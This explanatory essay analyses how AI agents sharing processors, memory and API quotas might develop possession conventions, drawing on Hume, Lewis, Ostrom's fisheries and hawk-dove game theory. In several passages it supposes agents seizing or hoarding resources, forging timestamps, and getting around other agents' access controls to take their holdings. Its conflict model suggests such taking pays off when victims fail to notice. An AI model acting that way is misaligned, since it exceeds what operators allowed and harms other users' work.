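# Property-like conventions and resource rights among AI agents

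## What possession, property and rights mean for software agents

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, by running commands, editing files, calling online services and sometimes spending money. Agents that work side by side use the same machines, accounts and datasets, so there must be some way to decide which agent uses what. Among people, customs of possession and property law settle many such questions. It is an open question whether agents could develop similar customs, and what people who own things alongside them would gain or lose if they did.

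Two agents that each need the same graphics processor (GPU), the chip most AI models run on, for an hour could settle who gets it in several ways. They could fight over it, even without meaning to. A reply in *Effects of CUDA out of memory on shared GPU*, a thread on a programmers' forum, explains that whoever asks for memory when the chip is full loses the running job. They could follow a first-come rule, which lets the agent already on the chip finish while the other looks elsewhere. They could also queue. Answering a complaint titled *A single user occupying all Bamboo's GPU node for days*, an administrator of the University of Geneva's cluster describes software that raises a job's priority the longer it waits and fits other jobs into the gaps if they don't delay any job ahead of them. Finally, the agents could bid for the hour, with the one that pays more getting it, or an administrator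 could assign it.

In each case, only one of the two agents ends up running on the chip. The cases differ in whether the other agent accepts this and in what would happen if it did not.

### Possession and property

*Possession* is actual control of a resource, whether or not anyone accepts it as rightful. An agent whose job is running on a processor possesses that processor, even if it gained control by crashing another agent's job. A *possession convention* is a shared expectation that whoever possesses a resource keeps it and others yield. A *property right* is a claim, accepted by others or enforced by an authority, to use a resource, exclude others from it or transfer it.

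An agent can stop possessing a resource and still have a property right to it. *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) describes the net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, where each crew chooses a spot at the start of the season. Even if a crew pulls up its net and moves, no other crew may fish the empty spot without asking. If the fishers followed only a possession convention, the spot would be free once the net came up. Similarly, an agent that has booked a processor until noon but finishes at half past eleven still has a right to the processor for the remaining half hour, though it no longer possesses it.

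Philosophers have long disagreed about whether property needs a state. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018) sets out the classic positions: Thomas Hobbes denied that property exists outside the state, John Locke thought natural law supplies it, and David Hume held that people invent it but can do so without political authority. The definition above matches Hume's view, since acceptance by others is enough. The philosopher David Lewis was stricter, and in *Convention* (1969) he declined to call land "property" merely because neighbours customarily leave a farmer alone on it. A squatter may have exclusive use of land, but someone with legal title can still have the police remove him.

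Every software agent is open to that kind of removal, because its *operator*, the person or company that runs it and is legally responsible for it, can take the processor away regardless of what the other agents accept. A right that agents recognise among themselves therefore holds only against other agents. Schlager and Ostrom call such rights *de facto* because users define and enforce them, and consider them less secure than *de jure* rights, which a government recognises.

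### Convention: each conforms because the others do

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, explained how possession turns into property without promises. Each person leaves other people's goods alone because it is in their own interest, provided the others do the same. His example is two men who row a boat together by a convention, or agreement, though neither has promised the other anything. He thought the rule about possessions grows slowly, as people repeatedly experience the inconvenience of breaking it, and that the ideas of property, right and obligation make sense only after possession has become stable.

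Lewis turned this into a definition. A regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. The situation must also be a coordination problem, in which people have several ways of fitting their actions together and need to settle on the same one. His fuller version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives it, adds that all this is common knowledge and that some other regularity could have worked instead. In one of Lewis's examples, people use grazing land, and nobody minds which portion he gets as long as no two people try to use the same one and none goes to waste. Eight agents with eight identical processors would be in the same position.

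Two agents with one processor between them are not in the position of Lewis's herders. Lewis stipulated that no herder ever thinks it worthwhile to take a neighbour's portion, which removes most of the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from the economist Robert Sugden, who considered the rule "fight if you are in possession, otherwise yield". Someone who follows this rule would rather that everyone else always yielded, so it fails Lewis's test for a convention. The rule can still enforce itself, but only if fighting leaves the intruder worse off than yielding. (The encyclopedia's sample payoffs don't meet this condition, because two fighters get half a unit each and the one who yields gets nothing, so yielding is never the better choice.) A possession convention is therefore a convention in Hume's looser sense, in which each party conforms because the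 others do, even if it would prefer them to act differently.

Some critics of Lewis think he asks for too much self-understanding even from people. For programs, whether or not software can "expect" anything, it is enough to ask whether an agent would act differently if the others stopped conforming. Many current agents fail even this test because they do not know that the others exist. *ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent running inside a container, a sealed-off environment on a shared machine, is by default unaware of agents in other containers. When a command fails for lack of memory, the agent may retry it repeatedly and make the shortage worse.

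Agents' behaviour can also look orderly by luck. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 run in which eleven coding agents shared one account with a model provider. Three failed because of dropped connections and server errors after using about 45,000 tokens each (the word fragments in which providers meter text). The other eight finished because their requests happened not to coincide, which someone who watched only those eight might have mistaken for turn-taking.

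### The bundle of rights in one API quota

Asking who owns a resource is often too coarse, because different parties can hold different rights to it. Schlager and Ostrom, writing about fisheries, split property into five such rights. The same split can be applied to an agent's API quota. An API is the interface through which one program uses another's service, and the quota caps how much a customer may use. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens, each measured per minute.

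- *Access* is the right to enter the resource. For the quota, this means holding a key that the service accepts.
- *Withdrawal* is the right to take the resource's products, as a fisher takes fish. The agent sends requests and receives answers, up to the limit.
- *Management* is the right to regulate how others use the resource, and to improve it. In an example from Anthropic's *Rate Limits API*, one workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) may make 1,000 of the organisation's 4,000 requests a minute and send 500,000 of its 10 million input tokens. Whoever sets that cap is managing.
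- *Exclusion* is the right to decide who has access, and how that access may pass to someone else. Whoever issues and revokes keys exercises it.
- *Alienation* is the right to sell or lease management, exclusion or both. A customer would exercise it by selling another firm the power to set the caps and issue the keys.

Access and withdrawal are rights to act under existing rules. The other three are rights over the rules, which is why Schlager and Ostrom treat them as more powerful. They name four positions: an *authorized user* has access and withdrawal, a *claimant* adds management, a *proprietor* adds exclusion, and an *owner* has all five rights.

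An agent with an ordinary API key is an authorized user. If its operator lets it divide the quota among other agents, it becomes a claimant, and if it may also hand out keys, it becomes a proprietor. None of these rights lets it change the limit of 4,000, which Anthropic sets for the whole organisation according to its usage tier. The customer manages only its own share of a resource that the provider manages as a whole.

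Alienation is easy to confuse with transferring units of the product, as when an agent passes its spare requests to another agent but gives it no say over the rules. Alaska's salmon fishers can sell their permits freely but still count as authorized users, because a state commission decides how many permits there are.

Exclusion seems to matter a good deal to how people treat a resource. Lobstermen from some harbours in Maine kept outsiders off their grounds, while those from others stopped defending their boundaries. Schlager and Ostrom report that men on defended grounds caught 60 percent more lobsters per trap than men on adjoining open grounds, and earned $22,929 a year compared with $16,449. The income figures cover only 27 men, and boundaries tended to survive where the shape of the coast made them easier to defend, so the right of exclusion cannot explain the whole difference.

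### What agents contend for

Whether a resource needs a rule depends on what kind of resource it is. Hume thought that property arises only for goods that are scarce and that can pass from one person to another without loss. His exceptions were air and water, which are valuable but so plentiful that nobody divides them. Economists now call a resource *rival* if one party's use takes it away from another, and *excludable* if someone can feasibly keep others out.

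| Resource | Rival? | What makes it excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Yes, though agents can take turns in tiny slices | A scheduler decides whose job runs |
| Memory | Yes, and a job that lacks it fails | Limits on each container |
| API quota | Yes, once demand nears the limit | Keys and workspace caps |
| Files and tasks | Reading a file: no. Editing it or doing the task: yes | Permissions, locks, assignment lists |
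| Money | Yes | Account credentials and spending limits |
| Names (web domains, user accounts) | Yes, since one name points to one holder | A registry that records the holder |
| Data | No, since a copy leaves the original intact | Secrecy and access controls, until someone copies it |

Scarcity can set in abruptly. Agyemang and colleagues ran simulated agents against a mock service that allowed 50 requests a minute. Five agents all finished their work, but when ten ran without coordination, all of them failed. With five agents the quota was plentiful, like air in Hume's example, so a rule for sharing it would have served no purpose.

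Memory needs separate treatment because agents use it so unevenly. *AgentCgroup* (2026) followed coding agents through 144 software tasks and found that memory, rather than processor time, limits how many can run together, with peaks up to 15.4 times the average. An agent with an exclusive claim large enough for its peak will leave most of that memory idle most of the time. Zou and colleagues compared ways of allocating memory on one small machine with 75 tasks. With no rule, 64 tasks succeeded. When each task had an exclusive right to its peak demand, reserved in advance, all 75 succeeded but took 6,837 seconds. When a scheduler gave no agent a fixed share and held commands back until there was room, all 75 succeeded in 3,254 seconds, about half the time.

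How excludable a resource is depends partly on how its provider chooses to sell it. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) distinguishes three tiers in which companies sell language model inference: dedicated chips for a single customer, reserved throughput, and shared capacity whose speed varies with the load. All three can run on much the same hardware.

A rule based on possession alone also protects holders that no longer need what they hold. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) reviews more than 40,000 problem reports from six agent frameworks and lists "zombie" processes, which linger after their work is over, among the recurring complaints. A zombie possesses its slot as fully as a working agent does, so if every other agent yields to it, no working agent can use the slot.

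### Three sources of order

If the two agents share the processor for a month without colliding, the cause might be the environment, an authority or the agents themselves, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which.

When the environment enforces a rule, compliance does not depend on the agent's choices. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the service returns an error when a customer exceeds its quota. Zou and colleagues built a scheduler that can delay an agent's commands. The agent cannot tell a delayed command from a slow one, so it need not know that a rule exists. Obeying such a rule is no evidence that an agent respects others' possessions, because it never had the chance to take them.

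When an authority enforces a rule, an agent can still break it and be penalized afterward. Boston University runs a program on its computing cluster that ends a job if all the processors the job requested sit idle for two hours. Until then, the user can hoard them. Compliance depends on how reliably the authority detects violations and how severe the penalty is.

Agents may also keep a rule because each does better by following it, given what the others will do. Breaking such a rule may still bring punishment. Before 1920, the lobstermen of each Maine harbour cut the ropes of traps that outsiders set on their grounds, without any officer's help. This deterrent lasted as long as the lobstermen found defending their grounds worthwhile.

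The three kinds of rule differ in what happens when one agent tries to take what another holds. Under a built-in rule, the attempt fails. Under an enforced rule, it succeeds, and an authority punishes the taker. Under a rule that agents follow because doing so benefits them, it succeeds, and any loss to the taker comes from how the other agents respond.

Real arrangements mix convention and enforcement, and enforcement, though easier to see, may not be why participants comply. American police punish people who drive on the left, but Lewis noted that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol". Agents that behave well on a monitored system may also be following a convention, and someone has to switch off the quota or the monitor, at least in a test, to find out.

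Rules that users keep among themselves can break down when newcomers arrive, which matters more for software agents than for fishers. In Valença, Brazil, fishermen divided an estuary by type of gear and drew lots for the best spots. This worked for decades because nobody else wanted to fish there. Then, as Schlager and Ostrom recount, a government loan scheme helped wealthy locals get nylon nets, and they hired crews with no fishing experience. Shootings followed, the old rules collapsed, and everyone eventually abandoned the overfished estuary. Newcomers took years to reach Valença, but an operator can start a dozen new agents in minutes. Unless someone has trained or instructed them, those agents start without the repeated experience that Hume thought the rule depends on.

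## Why respecting possession can be a stable rule

To explain why animals often leave one another's territories alone, biologists worked out when a convention of respecting possession can last without an enforcer. Their model needs only two contestants, a prize and a risk of injury. It doesn't assume that the contestants can make promises or plan ahead, so it is a reasonable starting point for software agents.

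### The hawk-dove game

Two contestants compete for a resource worth V to whichever gets it. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C through injury, so each can expect (V − C)/2. If only one fights, it gets V and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, they settle the contest by display, and each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect V/2. A *hawk* always fights, while a *dove* never fights and retreats if the other attacks.

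Suppose V is 4 and C is 10, so that two hawks expect −3 each. Neither a population of doves nor one of hawks can last, because a single hawk among doves gets 4 from every meeting while the doves get 2 from each other, and a single dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks get −3. The mix settles where both do equally well, which happens when contestants fight with probability V/C, or 0.4. Fighting then earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and giving way earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Nobody gains by switching, but injuries keep the average at 1.2, when contestants who never fought would average 2.

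In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) asked what changes when both contestants can see which of them was there first. Biologists call the first arrival the owner, though it has only possession and no property right. The *bourgeois* strategy, which Sugden raised against Lewis's definition, is to fight as owner and give way as intruder. When two bourgeois contestants meet, the owner gets 4 and the intruder gets 0, without a fight. If each is the owner half the time, each averages 2.

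An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that, once common, no rare alternative can displace by doing better. If E(J, I) is what a player of strategy J earns against a player of I, then I is stable if, for every alternative J, either E(I, I) is greater than E(J, I), or the two are equal and E(I, J) is greater than E(J, J). In the case of a tie, this means that players of J do worse against each other than players of I do against them.

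Bourgeois passes this test. A hawk among bourgeois contestants gets 4 as owner, but as intruder it meets an owner that fights and expects −3, for an average of 0.5. A dove expects 2 as owner, since neither side fights, and 0 as intruder, for an average of 1. Both do worse than bourgeois contestants, which average 2 against each other.

With V = 10 and C = 4 the result reverses. Two hawks now expect 3 each, so a hawk among bourgeois contestants averages (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5, while they average 5 against each other. Hawks spread until everyone fights and earns 3. Bourgeois cannot then return, because it gives way as intruder when fighting would earn more, and so averages only 1.5. In this game, respect for possession is stable only if the harm from injury exceeds the value of the prize. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal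 conflicts*, put a similar condition on the war of attrition, a related game in which the more persistent contestant wins. The rule holds only if the way an animal fights is damaging enough, even though animals that keep the rule normally never fight.

### Any visible difference will do

This arithmetic doesn't depend on the owner having come first. Under the reverse rule, the owner gives way and the intruder fights. With V = 4 and C = 10, a single newcomer to each population would earn the following.

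| Newcomer's strategy | Where everyone else is bourgeois | Where everyone else follows the reverse rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always fight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never fight | 1 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | 2 | −0.5 |
| Reverse rule | −0.5 | 2 |

Respecting possession is stable once it is common, and so is the reverse rule, under which the possessor gives way to the intruder. An agent that follows one rule when the others follow the opposite one does worst of all. For example, if a single agent respects possession and the rest follow the reverse rule, it fights to keep what it holds against intruders who also fight.

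Differences other than possession could also settle who yields. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) gives the example of a rule that whoever is facing the sun yields. Two software agents could defer to whichever has the lower process number, the older account or the name that comes first in the alphabet. An agent could even decide based on whether the other party is a human or an AI.

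Respect for possession depends on both parties agreeing about which of them is the owner. Maynard Smith and Parker report an experiment by Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies in California, whose males occupy hilltops where females come to mate. A strange male normally leaves as soon as the occupant challenges him. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in the dark in between. After two weeks, both males had been owners of the hilltop. Gilbert then released them on the same day, and they fought a long, physically damaging contest before one withdrew.

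If both contestants believe they are the owner in a fraction *e* of meetings, the bourgeois average falls from 2 to 2 − 5*e*. At 16 percent it is 1.2, no better than the average in the population that ignored possession. Software agents could face the same confusion if two records listed different holders for one processor, or if an agent returned from a pause to a slot that another agent had since taken.

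Contestants may also fake the cue. Maynard Smith and Parker considered animals that look bigger than they are, and found that this bluff generally spreads if opponents cannot detect it. An agent that could forge an earlier timestamp would have the same advantage under a first-come rule, so a rule based on timestamps needs a clock that the agents cannot edit.

### Why the reverse rule is rare

If deferring to owners and deferring to intruders are equally stable rules, about as many species should follow one as the other. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species in which intruders regularly displace owners: a social spider and a fish, the goldeye, which was observed in captivity. Something the simple game leaves out must favour the owner.

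In a 1982 book, Maynard Smith offered one possible explanation, which he called "infinite regress". If every intruder displaces the owner, each new owner soon loses the territory to the next arrival, and no animal stays long enough to breed. The hawk-dove table leaves out this problem because it awards V at the end of each contest. The same problem applies to a processor, where a job that takes an hour may never finish if each new agent evicts the one that is running.

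Sugden, writing about people, explained the convention by *salience*, the quality that makes one solution stand out from others that would work equally well. People readily connect an object with the person holding it, so strangers guessing which rule the others follow are likely to guess possession. This plausibly explains how a human convention starts, but it explains little about spiders and fish, and it would apply to AI agents only if they shared the human association.

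Another explanation is that owners have more to lose. People tend to ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. *The evolution of private property* (Gintis, 2007) models this effect as respect for property without legal enforcement, and gives territorial animals as a natural example.

Even a small difference in value can tip a population toward respecting possession. Let C be 10 again, but let the resource be worth 5 to the owner and 3 to the intruder. A population that ignores roles still fights with probability 0.4 and earns an average payoff of 1.2. A bourgeois newcomer, which fights only as owner, averages 1.45. A newcomer with the reverse rule, which fights only as intruder, averages 0.95. Respect for possession can therefore spread from this starting point, but the reverse rule cannot. Maynard Smith and Parker proved the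 equivalent result for the war of attrition. They also found that the reverse rule could still be stable if a population somehow arrived at it, so the extra value mainly affects which rule is likely to arise.

Kokko and colleagues got a similar result without assuming that owners are stronger or value the territory more. They objected to treating V and C as fixed, since a territory is worth less if challengers keep arriving. In their model, owners breed, while *floaters*, animals without a territory, can either challenge an owner or wait for one to die. Fights sometimes kill the loser. If floaters become more aggressive, more of them die, vacancies come up sooner for the survivors, and waiting becomes the better choice. With fewer floaters, owners also keep their territories for longer, which gives them more reason to defend them.

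The simulations began with a population in which everyone fights and used 1,000 random combinations of death rates, injury risk and search speed. In 592 runs the population evolved full or partial respect for owners, in 398 it went on fighting, and in 10 it evolved the reverse rule, in which owners give way to intruders. Those 10 runs had unusual conditions, with owners dying from causes other than fighting on average 44 times as fast as non-owners. The counts don't estimate how common each outcome is in nature, because the parameters were drawn evenly from a range of values rather than measured in real species. The reverse rule was stable wherever full respect was, but it was very hard to reach from a population of fighters.

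Many of these populations ended up with partial respect, in which owners always defend and floaters sometimes challenge them. In one example, floaters challenged in about 40 percent of encounters. When Kokko and colleagues added differences in strength, the figure fell to 23 percent, because strong animals had accumulated as owners and challenges were less likely to succeed.

### Do animals really follow the rule?

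For years the standard evidence was a study of speckled wood butterflies that the zoologist Nick Davies published in 1978. *Revisiting Davies 1978* (Sridhar, 2018), an interview with Davies, describes how he did it. Males perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and wait for females. When a second male flies in, the two spiral around each other for a few seconds and the intruder leaves. Davies netted owners, waited for another male to settle in the patch, and then released the original owner. To his surprise, the newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a minute or two and the previous owner had been there for hours. Five times he slipped a second male into an occupied patch without the owner noticing. When the two met, they fought much harder than usual.

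Changing who was in possession changed who won, as the bourgeois strategy requires. Gintis called the study "elegant and unambiguous" (quoted in Econlib, 2013).

Later studies have cast doubt on it. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males of the same species and saw aggressive fights, which averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days and became shorter later. According to Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, Wickman and Wiklund also found that an owner who left voluntarily could retake his patch from a newcomer. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, concluded from experiments that possession does not work as an arbitrary cue in this butterfly. Their evidence suggested that owners win because naturally more aggressive males end up holding the territories.

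*Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that more active speckled wood butterflies tend to win territorial contests, while age and body shape matter little. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) cite a cage experiment in which males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests over it. Leimar and McNamara think owners generally win because they fight better or value winning more.

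Davies told Sridhar that he had been too quick to adopt the arbitrary-cue explanation. One worry was that time in the net had cooled the owners and slowed them down, though owners he released into empty patches quickly reoccupied them. He also regretted never checking whether the coloured spots he painted on the butterflies affected which one won. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* describes a later study in which speckled woods with a red spot beat those with a green one more often than not.

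The males may not be contesting a territory. Butterflies have no weapons, and Takeuchi argues that a male cannot reliably tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. On his account, each male chases the other because it might be a receptive female, and the one who gives up first leaves the patch. If he is right, observers have mistaken failed courtship for a rule about possession.

The idea that animals weigh V against C, whatever decides the winner, holds up better than the rest of the hawk-dove account. Davies thought the intruders in his study gave up so quickly because a patch that would soon be vacant anyway was not worth a big fight. He compared the patches to seats on a bus, where everyone gets a turn. Contests are longer where patches are scarcer, as one would expect if animals weigh V against C. The patches still had some value, though. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in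 *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, put pairs of males in an enclosure with a single patch, and the resident got about twice as many matings as the other male.

Evidence from other species is mixed. If respect for possession were purely a convention, the length of possession would not matter. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed pairs of birds from their territories and released them after replacements had moved in. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win, which fits the idea that owners learn what a place is worth.

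The best evidence for a convention may come from Hans Kummer's work on hamadryas baboons, which Maynard Smith and Parker cited. Kummer left a male and an unfamiliar female together for 15 minutes while a second male watched, then let the second male in. The second male avoided a conflict and left the female with the first. When Kummer later swapped the two males' roles, using a different female, the first arrival again kept her. Differences in strength cannot explain both results, because the same male would have been stronger each time. However, the first male may have valued the female a little more because he had already put effort into the bond.

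Counting who wins fights can also understate respect for possession. If intruders respect owners, most never start a fight, so studies of fights alone leave them out. Kokko and colleagues mention a study of cichlid fish that excluded the 95 percent of encounters in which the intruder simply retreated. The count can overstate respect too, because owners may win nearly every fight in a population with no respect for possession if the strongest animals hold the territories. A log of agents' disputes over processors would have both problems. To find out whether agents respect possession, researchers need to know how often agents come across a resource in use and leave it alone.

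### What carries over to AI agents

Contestants can play this game even without brains or genes, provided they meet repeatedly, can tell who is in possession, and change their behaviour (or get replaced) according to how well they do. Krier (2008), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, distinguishes convergence from cooperation, in which individuals work together toward a shared purpose. The bourgeois rule could arise by convergence among agents that never exchange a message. In place of natural selection, operators might keep and copy the agents that get the most done, or the agents might learn from rewards.

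The numbers are much less certain than the structure, and what follows is inferred from the arithmetic, not observed in real agents. The biggest uncertainty is C, the harm from losing a fight. An animal that loses a serious fight may not live to compete again, whereas an agent can often restart from a saved copy within seconds. Suppose this lowers C from 10 to 3 while V stays at 4. Two hawks now expect 0.5 each instead of −3, and a hawk among bourgeois agents averages 2.25, against their 2. Hawks take over, and everyone ends up with 0.5. Reducing the harm from defeat has left all the agents worse off, because they now have fights they used to avoid. The loss is greatest when C is just below V, and it disappears as C approaches zero.

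C can rise again because a crash can destroy hours of unsaved work, and an operator may shut down an agent that keeps killing other jobs. These losses deter an agent only if its training or instructions give it a reason to avoid them. The agents that Zou and colleagues described did not respond to the losses they suffered, and they made a memory shortage worse by retrying failed commands.

V will differ from one resource to another. A processor on a cluster where jobs finish every few minutes is like one of Davies's seats on a bus, and an agent loses little by waiting for the next. An agent with a deadline and only one suitable processor is more like a floater with a short life and poor prospects of finding a territory, and in the model of Kokko and colleagues everyone fights under those conditions. Possession can also raise V without any endowment effect. If an agent is most of the way through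 a job and cannot save its progress, it loses more by being evicted than a newcomer would lose by waiting. That difference favours respecting possession, but it would shrink if developers made jobs easier to save and resume.

An agent following the bourgeois rule averages 2 only if it is the owner in half of its contests. Among software agents, some may nearly always arrive first because they have faster connections or started earlier. With V = 4 and C = 10, an agent that always arrives second gets 0 every time, but yielding is still its best choice because fighting an owner would bring −3. The rule can therefore be stable even if some agents get nothing from it.

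Stability in this sense also protects only against rare newcomers. In an animal population, a new strategy starts with one or a few individuals. But thousands of AI agents may run on the same model, and a single update could change how all of them treat possession on the same day. If every agent switches from bourgeois to the reverse rule at once, each still averages 2 in the simple game, and none gains by switching back alone.

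### What a model can establish

In the hawk-dove game, respect for possession can sustain itself without goodwill or an authority to enforce it, provided that there is a visible difference between the parties and fighting does more harm than the prize is worth. Under this model, respect for possession should break down when, for example, losing a fight does little harm, resources become scarce, or both parties have reason to think they were first.

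Maynard Smith and Parker noted that a strategy can be shown to be stable only against a specified set of alternatives, so the hawk-dove model's conclusions hold only for the strategies it includes. The agents in their model could fight or give way. Software agents can also split the contested time, pay for it, appeal to an operator, or start copies of themselves to join the queue. Respecting possession might lose to any of these strategies even if it beats always fighting and always giving way.

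The model also cannot show which rule produced an observed pattern. Speckled wood butterflies seemed to follow the bourgeois strategy until other researchers varied the conditions. The useful experiments separated possession from everything that usually comes with it, as Kummer did when he swapped his baboons' roles. The same design would be easy to use with software agents. In one set of trials, an experimenter could give the processor first to agent A half the time and to agent B the other half. In a second set, both agents would start with a record that they were there first. Their jobs would be equally urgent throughout. If the agents follow a possession convention, the winner should change with the roles in the first set, and disputes should break out in the second.

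## When agents produce and when they take

The hawk-dove game assumes that the prize already exists, but agents also produce things. Processor time or tokens that they use to take or defend resources are not available for production. Economists call this taking and defending *appropriation*. An agent appropriates when it submits duplicate jobs to hold its place in a queue or keeps checking whether anyone has touched its files.

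The economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between production and appropriation in 1954. According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007), he was probably the first to do so, but his model got little attention until Jack Hirshleifer, Herschel Grossman and others took up the subject decades later.

### How much each side spends on fighting

Suppose two parties each start with one unit of a resource, such as an hour of processor time, and divide it between fighting and production. Each unit put into production makes one unit of output. All the output goes into a common pot, which the parties divide according to how much each put into fighting. The *contest success function* is the rule that turns fighting effort into a share of the pot, or into a chance of winning all of it. In the simplest version, a party's share is its fraction of the total fighting effort. If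 the parties put G₁ and G₂ into fighting, the first gets G₁/(G₁ + G₂) of the pot.

If each party spends 0.1 on fighting, they produce 1.8 and get 0.9 each. But either could do better by spending more. A party that raised its spending to 0.35 would shrink the pot to 1.55 but take 78 percent of it, or 1.21, leaving the other 0.34. The other party has the same incentive, so spending rises on both sides.

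It stops rising when a little more fighting gains a party as much as it costs. Extra effort raises the first party's share at the rate G₂/(G₁ + G₂)², and it shrinks the pot one for one, a loss the party bears in proportion to its share. Gain and loss balance when

G₂(2 − G₁ − G₂)/(G₁ + G₂)² = G₁/(G₁ + G₂).

If both spend the same amount G, this reduces to (1 − G)/2G = 1/2, so G is 1/2. Each party spends half its resources on fighting, together they produce 1, and each ends with 0.5. A party that spent 0.4 or 0.6 instead would end with 0.49. If neither spent anything on fighting, each would end with 1.

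In a more general version of the model, each party's share is proportional to its fighting effort raised to a power *m*, called the *decisiveness* of the contest. When *m* is low, extra effort brings less and luck matters more. Each party then devotes a fraction *m*/(1 + *m*) of its means to fighting and keeps 1/(1 + *m*). If *m* is 1/4, each devotes 0.2 of its means to fighting and ends with 0.8.

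All of these rules make the strong assumption that the slightest effort against an undefended opponent takes the whole pot, so two unarmed parties cannot stay unarmed. Hirshleifer also studied a function in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts, so that the first party's share is 1/(1 + e^(*k*(G₂ − G₁))). With *k* at 1, a party that spends 0.1 against an opponent that spends nothing wins only 52 percent of the pot, slightly less than it would have had by producing. Two unarmed parties then have no reason to arm. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, likewise found that even parties who meet only once, with no property rights, need not end up in conflict.

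Which function applies therefore matters a great deal, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate one from data. For software agents, the function may sometimes be clear from the system's rules. For example, a scheduler that divides processor time in proportion to the number of jobs each agent submits uses a contest success function with *m* equal to 1, and it rewards agents for submitting jobs they don't need.

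Agents waste more time scrambling for resources when they have more competitors. Grossman's *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* (2001) includes a model in which agents scramble for resources from a common pool and then need both resources and time to produce anything. If resources and time matter equally to production, two agents each spend a third of their time on the scramble. With 100 agents and the same resources per head, each spends almost half.

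### Why the poorer side does so well

If one party starts with 1.4 and the other with 0.6, the total is still 2. The balance between gain and loss depends only on the total, so each still puts 0.5 into fighting. The richer party produces 0.9 and the poorer 0.1. They split their combined output evenly, so both end with 0.5.

Hirshleifer (1991) called this the paradox of power. He argued that it arises because poorer contenders have reason to fight harder. Here the poorer party puts 83 percent of its resources into fighting, compared with 36 percent for the richer one.

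The two end up exactly equal only if the poorer party has at least 0.5 to put into fighting. If they start with 1.6 and 0.4, the poorer party puts everything into fighting and ends with 0.49, while the richer party ends with 0.61. The gap still narrows a lot, and the poorer party ends with more than it started with, so it would oppose secure property. Equality also requires that both sides be indifferent to risk and that their contributions to production be interchangeable. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one if conflict is decisive enough. In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) report an experiment with people that gives some support for the narrowing.

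Differences in productivity have a similar effect. Suppose both parties hold one unit of means, but the first can turn a unit into four units of output and the second into only one. The first party gives up four times as much output for each unit it puts into fighting, so it fights less. It puts in 0.42 units to the other's 0.83 and gets a third of their combined output of 2.5. The more productive party ends with 0.83 and the less productive one with 1.67. If property were secure, they would have 4 and 1. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of history, kings and knights lived better than the people who produced their food. Among agents, it would mean that the most productive have the most to gain from secure rights.

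### When one side fights better

So far a unit of fighting effort has counted equally whoever spends it. Suppose instead that the first party is *a* times as effective, perhaps because it is better at finding ways around another agent's access controls. Its share becomes *a*G₁/(*a*G₁ + G₂). The gains and losses now balance when

- G₂(2 − G₁ − G₂) = G₁(*a*G₁ + G₂) for the stronger party, and
- *a*G₁(2 − G₁ − G₂) = G₂(*a*G₁ + G₂) for the weaker one.

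Dividing the first equation by the second gives G₂² = *a*G₁², so the weaker party spends √*a* times as much on fighting as the stronger. The stronger party's share is therefore √*a*/(1 + √*a*). They still spend half of their combined resources on fighting, which leaves a pot of 1.

| Relative effectiveness (*a*) | Stronger party spends | Weaker party spends | Stronger party ends with | Weaker party ends with |
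|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

A party that fights 100 times as effectively as the other party ends with 0.91, out of combined means of 2. It is better off under secure rights if it holds more than 0.91, because it can keep its whole holding and spend nothing on fighting. For example, secure rights are better for it if each party holds 1, but taking is better if it holds 0.5 and the other party holds 1.5.

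With equal holdings, the stronger party never gains from taking, however large *a* becomes, because √*a*/(1 + √*a*) is always below 1. This result depends on how the weaker party responds. At *a* = 100, the weaker party gives up almost all of its production to fight, so there is little left to take. If it put only 0.1 into defence and kept producing with the rest, the stronger party could end with about 1.81. So a strong agent has reason to prefer secure rights to taking if the victim would stop working and resist, but much less reason if the victim would keep working because it hasn't noticed the threat or can't do anything about it. The same comparison matters for people who hold property alongside capable agents.

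### Secure claims without a state

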